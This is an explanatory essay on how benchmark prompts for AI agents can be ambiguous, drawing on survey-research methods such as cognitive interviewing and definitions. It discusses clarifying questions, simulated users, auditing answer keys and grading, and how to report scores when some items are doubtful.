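In a separate set of 300 office-work sessions, Gulati and colleagues let agents decide for themselves when to ask questions. The agents usually asked their first question late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked it 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked it halfway through. If the missing information was the goal, a correct reply that late would not recover much. A low score in a test that allows questions may therefore reflect when the agent asked rather than what it asked. Conversational interviewers avoided this problem because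 they usually gave explanations before the respondent had committed to an answer.

### Replies that were available but rarely used

Newer models may still ask almost no questions, even when they could get a reply. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out web tasks for someone wearing a camera, such as finding the product the person is holding. In 28 tasks, the request could refer to several objects in view. If an agent asked a question, its first one received a prewritten reply that identified the right object by its position, its order in the video or its appearance.

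Agents asked a question in only seven of 336 runs across six models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Six of those seven runs succeeded, compared with 59% of the rest. Seven runs are far too few to estimate the benefit of a reply, and the models that asked were also among the strongest.

A version that stated the final requirements in text gives a better indication. Agents succeeded in 97% of those runs, but in only 62.5% when they watched the video as they worked and could ask questions. The text version also didn't require them to recognize objects, so ambiguity accounts for only part of the difference.

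Many successes without a reply involved a lucky choice. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs by four models and found that in 69 of them the agent had chosen an item while the request still had at least two plausible meanings that called for different items. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have taken these runs as evidence that the agents had understood the request.

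### The simulated user as interviewer

A human interviewer can explain a definition wrongly, reveal too much or treat respondents differently. A simulated user can make the same mistakes, and any of them would change the score of the model that asked the question.

Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks after a correct reply and 10% after a wrong one, and always asks. If r is the share of replies that are correct:

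score = 90r + 10(1 − r)

The agent scores 86% with a simulated user that is right 95% of the time, about as often as the interviewers were, and 74% with one that is right only 80% of the time. A reader who assumed the replies were reliable would blame the agent for the 12-point drop.

Pu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and gave it the complete prompt, the shortened one and a list of what they had removed. They do not report how often the simulated user's replies were correct. This would be fairly easy to measure by comparing each reply with the deleted text, much as Conrad and Schober compared interviewers' explanations with the official definitions.

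LHAW's simulated user did not have the hidden tests or a worked solution, so it could not directly reveal the answer, but it could still reveal more than the agent had asked for. Its standard instructions were to find what was missing from the short prompt and supply it exactly, but also to answer only the question. An agent might therefore get everything at once by asking vaguely for more details, but learn only a file's name if it asked a precise question about that file.

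Pu and colleagues wrote stricter instructions for the simulated user in MCP-Atlas. It could state only what was explicit in the complete prompt, could not explain how to do the task, and had to say when it didn't know something. The three benchmarks therefore differed in their simulated users as well as their tasks, which makes it harder to explain why replies recovered 56% of the loss on one and 19% on another.

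Models can also get different help because they ask differently. Some of this variation is fair, since a better question should get a more useful reply. But LHAW's simulated user also generated its wording with some randomness, so the same question could get different replies. A tester could measure this randomness by sending the simulated user identical questions many times. The tester could then compare the accuracy of the replies each model received to see whether the simulated user favoured one of them, much as survey researchers check for differences between interviewers.

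EgoUseBench avoids the problem by fixing the replies in advance. Every model gets the same words, but a careless question gets the same reply as a precise one. Chen and colleagues accept this and use the replies to measure whether agents ask, not how well. Two people independently reviewed eight of the tasks with ambiguous requests, including their replies, and both accepted seven.

### Separating the task from the asking

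Letting models question a simulated user changes what a benchmark measures, even if the simulated user is perfectly reliable. The score then depends both on a model's ability at the task and on its skill at noticing gaps in the prompt, asking about them and using the replies. A single score combines these abilities, but testing each model under three conditions can separate them.

In this hypothetical example, two models attempt the same tasks with a complete prompt, with an unclear prompt, and with an unclear prompt plus replies to their questions.

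| | Complete prompt | Unclear prompt | Unclear prompt with replies | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 25% |
| Model B | 80 | 40 | 76 | 90% |

The first column measures ability at the task when the intended reading is clear. The difference between the first two columns, 40 points for both models, is the cost of the unclear prompt. The share recovered is:

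(score with replies − unclear score) ÷ (complete score − unclear score)

Model A recovers 10 of its 40 points and Model B recovers 36. If a tester published only the scores with replies, B would lead by 16 points, although A is better at the work itself.

Something similar happened in LHAW. These are the results for its 31 outcome-critical coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Complete prompt (%) | Unclear prompt (%) | Unclear prompt with replies (%) |
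|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 45 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84 | 26 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 39 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 | 0 | 71 |

GPT-5.2 came last with complete prompts and first when the models could ask. Across all the coding tasks, it asked in 81% of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%. With only 31 tasks, some of the 23-point gap between them in the last column could be chance, but replies clearly changed how the models compared.

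GPT-5.2's 0% needs a different explanation. It also solved every divergent and every benign coding task with the unclear prompt, which is the pattern we would expect if Pu and colleagues had used its own runs to sort the tasks into categories. If they did, the 0% is a result of the sorting, and GPT-5.2 would probably have solved a few of the tasks it failed if it had tried again without any replies. Claude solved 45% of those tasks with the unclear prompt, so the missing information was not essential for every model. Testers can avoid this problem by selecting tasks with one set of runs and measuring scores with another.

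The three conditions still don't show why a model fails to recover. It may not have asked, or it may have received the right reply and used it badly. A fourth condition would separate these explanations by supplying the information early without waiting for a question, as Gulati and colleagues did. If Model A scored 86 in that condition, it would have lost only four points from getting the information in a later message instead of the original prompt. The other 26 points, from 86 down to 60, would be lost because it had to rely on its own questions and the replies to them.

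A tester can also let models ask questions about prompts that are already complete. Any questions would be unnecessary, and any drop in the score would show that the question tool or its instructions distract the model.

### Help without a question

Most tests of AI agents use the request-only version of interviewing. The simulated user gives information only when asked, even when the agent has gone badly wrong. In the survey experiments, that restriction reduced accuracy, and interviewers in the field study rarely waited for a request. The AI results therefore probably understate how much an attentive person could help by watching an agent work.

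A harness could offer help that the agent hasn't asked for. Conrad and Schober tried a computer questionnaire that offered a definition when the respondent had been inactive for a set time. Inactivity is a poor sign of misunderstanding in a software agent, but a harness could check for other signs, such as opening the wrong file or starting work on the wrong deliverable. A simulated user could then point out the mistake before the agent did more work based on it.

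Correcting agents during a task would make comparisons between models harder. An agent would receive help if it made an obvious early mistake, but not if its mistake was harder to see. The person or program that decided when to intervene would also affect the score, and a correction could give away part of the solution. A tester could avoid these problems by giving every model the same explanation before it starts, but the explanation would then be part of the prompt.

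## Repairing the item or the grading instead

A benchmark author who puts the explanation in the prompt can write it once, check it and reuse it. Designers of self-administered questionnaires similarly look for misreadings before the survey starts, then reword the question or print a definition beside it. Benchmark authors can do the same, and can also change how they grade.

### How survey designers look for misreadings

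In the oldest method, the conventional pretest, interviewers put the questionnaire to a few people as they would in the real survey, then describe which questions caused trouble. Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, explain that this misses many misreadings because people can misunderstand a question without giving any sign of it.

Cognitive interviews try to find out what people think as they answer a question. The interviewer reads the question and has the person think aloud, or asks follow-up questions, such as what a particular word meant to them. Researchers compare these accounts with the intended reading, revise the question and test it again.

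William Belson developed an early version of this method in London in the 1960s. His interviewers returned to people the day after an ordinary survey interview, reminded them of a question and their answer, and asked, "exactly what did you think the question meant?" They then asked how the person had worked out the answer and whether they would now answer differently. This could expose a misreading behind an answer that looked normal. Modern interviewers ask during the interview or straight after it, because people are poor at recalling what they were thinking the day before.

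The results depend on who does the testing. Presser and colleagues describe an experiment in which three organizations tested the same questionnaire, and the problems they found only partly overlapped. Another study found that some follow-up questions created difficulties. People asked for more detail struggled to choose an answer, while those simply asked for an answer had little trouble.

### How many testers it takes

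Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, worked out how many interviews a pretest needs. Let p be the share of interviews in which a problem occurs, and d the chance that the interview reveals it when it does. The chance of finding the problem at least once in n interviews is:

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in one interview in 20 and interviewers always notice it, 14 interviews give about an even chance of finding it and 58 give a 95% chance. If interviewers notice it only 40% of the time, a 95% chance requires 148 interviews.

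Blair and Conrad also ran an experiment in which they damaged the wording of 60 questions from real surveys and had interviewers test them on 90 people. The interviews revealed 210 different problems. Blair and Conrad then drew random samples of different sizes from the 90 interviews to see how many problems a smaller pretest would have found. Samples of five interviews contained fewer than a quarter of the problems on average, samples of 20 contained half, and it took samples of 50 to reach 80%. Small samples were more likely to include serious problems than minor ones, but some serious problems appeared only in large samples.

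An ordinary questionnaire would have fewer problems, since these questions were damaged on purpose. Some of the 210 may also be false alarms, which tend to be rare and would make small samples look worse than they are.

### Definitions on the screen

Once designers know which words cause trouble, they can define them. Few web respondents open definitions they have to request, so Peytchev, Conrad and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing respondents' use of definitions in web surveys*, compared definitions that were always visible with ones that appeared when people moved the mouse over a word. People consulted the visible definitions more, whatever their length. Those who completed practice questions meant to encourage them to use the definitions requested fewer. For surveys with few questions, Peytchev and colleagues recommend showing the definition with the question.

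Showing a definition doesn't ensure that people read it. In *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, Spiegelman and Conrad (2025) tested ways of presenting definitions on 1,014 online respondents in seven conditions. One question asked how many hours of television people had watched in the past week, and its definition excluded films, streamed programmes and anything watched on a computer or phone. Some people saw the definition as a dense paragraph, some saw it as three short bullet points, and others could play a recording of either the full paragraph or a shorter, more conversational version. Two groups got both text and a recording.

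The researchers didn't know how much television anyone had watched, but they knew whether each definition should raise or lower the answers. A definition that excludes streaming should lower the reported hours of television, and one that counts commuting as work should raise the reported hours of work. They put all the answers on a common scale, in standard deviations, where a higher score means closer agreement with the definition.

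| Definition | Average score | Read in full (%) | Played in full (%) | Median time for 12 questions (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.126 | – | – | 93 |
| Dense text | −0.032 | 29 | – | 130 |
| Bulleted text | 0.008 | 65 | – | 160 |
| Long recording | −0.025 | – | 39 | 288 |
| Short recording | 0.012 | – | 47 | 198 |
| Dense text and long recording | 0.013 | 53 | 29 | 222 |
| Bulleted text and short recording | 0.063 | 78 | 35 | 192 |

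Every format did better than no definition. The best, bulleted text with a short recording, scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher. The average gain is modest, but a definition can only change the answers of people whose circumstances it affects. The score also has a weakness, because someone who overcorrects and reports too little television counts as agreeing more closely with the definition.

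"Read in full" means a person stayed on the page long enough to read the text. This is easier with short text, which accounts for some of the gap between 29% and 65%. But people with the bulleted text also spent longer on the questions than people with the dense paragraph, although they had less to read. This suggests that they read more of it.

### Where rewording reaches its limit

According to Conrad and Schober, rewording can fix a question only if the misunderstandings concern just a few parts of the definition and the same ones recur from person to person. Their question about moving expenses meets both conditions, and they suggest rewording it to ask about "professional moving, not including your own transportation costs".

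The furniture question meets neither condition. Misunderstandings arose in 23 of the 26 parts of its definition, so no short rewording would be enough. A designer could ask about each part separately, but then every respondent would have to answer all the questions, including the many who had never needed help.

Benchmark authors can mostly avoid this limit because each item concerns one particular file or table. If the file has blank lines but no other oddities, a line-counting item only has to specify whether blank lines count. The prompt can also run to several pages, which would tire a survey respondent.

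The item's author still has to notice the choice that needs specifying. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many faulty items to "solution fixation", in which someone who has already written a solution takes its choices for granted and forgets that the instructions don't mention them. One item in BixBench, a set of biology data-analysis tasks, concerns all significantly differentially expressed genes, but the reference program first drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the item never mentions. One sentence would repair the item, but experts who reviewed and corrected the benchmark missed the problem.

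Extra detail can also give away part of the task. In another BixBench item, the model must compare gene activity between patients and healthy controls. The reference program adjusts for sex, but the prompt doesn't mention this. Adding "adjust for sex" would make the item clear, but it would also supply the answer if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model adjusts when it should. In that case the item's author could instead accept any defensible analysis.

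### Pretesting a benchmark item

Belson's method of asking people what they thought a question meant also works for benchmarks. Several people or models who haven't seen the key read the prompt and its files, then write down what they would deliver and which choices they would have to make. The item's author then compares their accounts with the key.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that this would catch. A prompt asks the model to "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that the prompt never names. A solver's plan to sort by date, oldest first, would reveal the problem immediately.

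The solvers shouldn't see the answer key before they answer, because it can make the intended reading look obvious. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers had the tests and the reference solution from the start. This works well for spotting mismatches between the prompt and the tests, but less well for learning how a fresh reader would understand the prompt.

Blair and Conrad's formula roughly estimates how many solvers an author needs. Suppose 30% of competent solvers would choose an unintended reading and 80% of those would reveal it in their accounts. Five solvers would have a 75% chance of exposing the problem. If only 10% would choose that reading, the chance falls to 34%. Five runs of one model are less informative than five independent solvers, because a model often repeats the same default reading.

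Reviewers should also find the sentence in the prompt that states each requirement the grading enforces. Tu and colleagues describe an item in ScienceAgentBench that tells the model to save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules. The grading script searches the file for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a model that follows the instructions fails. Human reviewers had missed this over several rounds of review.

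A prompt that leaves out a requirement isn't always faulty, because a programmer may be able to infer the requirement from the surrounding code. OpenAI therefore gave its auditing agents access to the code, so that they could tell which missing requirements a careful reader could infer.

Some faults appear only when somebody runs the grader. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that runs graders on deliberately right and wrong answers. In 27 of 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the official grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One grader checked a list of genes but didn't lower the score when the list was padded with wrong entries.

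Survey researchers have also found that reading a questionnaire and watching people use it reveal different problems. In a study that Presser and colleagues describe, the potential problems identified by expert reviews and similar checks differed greatly from the problems that appeared in recordings of interviews. Wang and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in benchmarks. Their auditing program found serious problems in more tasks when it could read records of agents attempting them. Without the records, it rated only about half of these problems as serious.

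### When strong models reject the key

Authors can also look for items on which strong models agree with each other but not with the answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) developed a statistical version of this check and applied it to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models.

On a sound item, stronger models usually match the answer key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key is probably wrong. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted two curves to the models' answers. In the first, a sufficiently strong model would always match the key, and in the second, it never would. An item is more suspicious the better the second curve fits compared with the first.

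Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%, so a benchmark author can use the idea without the statistics. However, the labels for which keys were wrong came from GPT-5.4, which used assessments from several strong models. If those models shared a mistake, a false alarm would count as a correct detection.

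The check is also better at finding wrong answer keys than ambiguous items. The two percentages exclude items that GPT-5.4 labeled subjective, and Land and Bikel report that items without a single defensible answer mostly ranked lower on the list. If strong models split between two readings of an ambiguous item, their answers don't converge on an alternative to the key.

Checking only the items that models fail also biases the repair, because corrections to those items can only raise the models' scores. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the items the models passed.

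### Models as pretesters

The largest audits now use models to read the items. Tu and colleagues gave a model each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software set-up, and asked it to find contradictions and missing requirements. They compared its findings with 24 faults that experts had corrected in 50 BixBench tasks. Wang and colleagues used an agent that could open files and run commands. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) reports a similar test on survey questions with planted flaws. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used the probabilities that small models gave to multiple-choice options.

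| What did the checking | Known faults | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, Tu and colleagues | 24 in BixBench | 54 |
| Five models together, Tu and colleagues | The same 24 | 83 |
| One agent, Wang and colleagues | The same 24 | 63 |
| One agent with records of past attempts, Wang and colleagues | 21 in Terminal-Bench 2 | 67 |
| Best method in *LLMs for survey pretesting* | Flaws planted in 20 survey questions | 75 |
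| Small models' answer probabilities | 9 in a sample of MMLU | 22–44 |

Like the three survey organizations, the five models found partly different problems, so they did much better together than any one model did alone. Their audit of all 50 tasks cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. All five also found the two dropped samples that the experts had missed. The only fault that none of them found even partly was an ambiguous term, "frequency ratio". This is only one case, but people also tend to miss ambiguity in phrases that look clear.

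The models also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran their agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported at least one major problem in 25.7% of them. People reviewed 56 of these problems and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partly correct reports. For 25 problems that the agent had found in SWE-bench Verified with the help of past attempts, the figure was 92%. The 25.7% is therefore the share of tasks that need human review, and some of those tasks will turn out to be sound.

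A very strict checklist can flag almost every question in a benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026) had models check multiple-choice questions for the kinds of writing flaws that teachers learn to avoid. It found two or more flaws in 43% of the questions in the ARC benchmark and 96% of those in CQA. An author can't drop 96% of a benchmark, so someone still has to decide which flaws could change an answer.

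Reviewers can also overcorrect. One BixBench question asks for the difference between two medians, and an expert added an instruction to report it as a decimal, not a percentage. The judge already accepted both formats, so the instruction only added another way for a model to fail.

### Accepting more than one answer

An author who can't or doesn't want to clarify the wording can change the grading. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions from an existing question-answering benchmark and found that more than half were ambiguous. That count is generous because it includes any question that at least one annotator considered ambiguous. They listed every plausible answer they could find and, for each one, rewrote the question so that it had only that answer.

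In this task, a model has to find all the answers and write the clarified questions itself. A successor, *ASQA* (2022), asks for one paragraph that covers all the readings. It excludes 417 questions with more than six readings, including one with 46, because no coherent paragraph could cover them all. Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, later improved coverage by 15% by searching a large collection of unambiguous questions generated from Wikipedia. The score therefore depends partly on how thoroughly a system searches for readings, which is a different skill from working out what one person meant.

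A simpler use of such a list is to accept any answer on it, for example both 88 and 100 for a line-counting item. The list then has to be complete, since a model that chooses a reasonable reading nobody listed still fails. *What Is a Clarification?* examined AmbigQA's lists and found missing readings, wrong answers and questions that had only one answer unless reworded. The paper's checked and repaired set has only 100 questions.

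A grader can also give credit for a stated assumption. If a physics question doesn't specify which of two conventions to use, a model that names its convention gets credit when its result is right under that convention. This suits real use, because a person who reads the assumption can correct it. But a model could choose an assumption that makes the task trivial, so the item's author should decide in advance which assumptions are reasonable. A model that gives the same answer without naming its convention would fail, so the score also depends on whether a model tends to state its assumptions.

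The third option is to have people judge whether the result would serve the person who asked for it. GDPval does this with experts, who can reward a sensible but unexpected reading of the request. But experts are expensive, disagree with each other, and bring their own readings. Land and Bikel also cite earlier findings that people comparing answers give too little weight to facts and too much to presentation.

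### Reporting a score when some items are doubtful

Until the author repairs the doubtful items, a tester can report how much they affect the score. Suppose reviewers flag 12 of a benchmark's 100 items, and a model passes 70 of the 88 clean items and four of the 12 flagged ones.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | (70 + 4) ÷ 100 | 74% |
| Score on clean items | 70 ÷ 88 | 79.5% |
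| Lower bound | (70 + 0) ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Upper bound | (70 + 12) ÷ 100 | 82% |

The bounds are the lowest and highest scores the model could get on all 100 items after a repair, if its results on the clean items stayed the same. The lower bound counts the four passes as failures because they may have come from memory or a lucky guess. The bounds cover only the uncertainty about the flagged items. The 79.5% also has the usual sampling error, which is about eight points either way with 88 clean items.

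A second model might pass 68 clean items and nine flagged ones. It would lead on the raw score, 77% to 74%, but trail on the clean items, 77.3% to 79.5%. A tester who published only one of these comparisons would be deciding which model appears better.

Reviewers should flag items without knowing which ones the models failed. If they dropped a random 12 of the first model's 26 failures, its score would rise to 74 out of 88, or 84%, even if every item was sound. A higher score after a clean-up is therefore weak evidence that the removed items were faulty. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their agent had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Some of that rise could come from removing hard tasks.

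Deleting items can also change what a benchmark measures. Suppose 20 of the 100 items are long tasks involving many files, and 10 of the 12 flagged items are among them. Deleting the flagged items reduces long tasks from 20% of the benchmark to 11%, so the new score is a weaker measure of performance on them. This could well happen, because faults are more common in complicated tasks. The agent reported major problems in 38.4% of professional tasks and 13.2% of mathematics problems.

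Repairing an item helps preserve the benchmark's mix of tasks. Zhai and colleagues revised many of the faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam instead of only deleting them, and models' overall scores rose by 7–10 points on average. When items can't be repaired, a tester can report each kind of task separately so readers can see which kinds have become scarce.

### When vagueness belongs in the test

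Real requests are often vague, so a benchmark with all the vagueness removed will overstate how well a model would handle them. An agent working on real software will get bug reports like those behind SWE-bench Pro, and a tester may want to measure precisely how well it deals with them.

Such items are often faulty because the grading is more specific than the request. "Sort the records" is a fair item if the grader accepts any sensible order, but not if it accepts only an order that nobody mentioned. An author who wants to keep the vague wording can use one of the looser grading methods or let the model ask questions, while one who wants to measure sorting should name the order.

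The two purposes need separate scores, so an author who wants both has to write a vague and a complete version of each task. Deleting details to make the vague version may produce a request that nobody would send, like the line-counting task in AM-Bench that named a file but asked for nothing. Requests that people actually wrote, paired with their explanations when asked what they meant, are more realistic.
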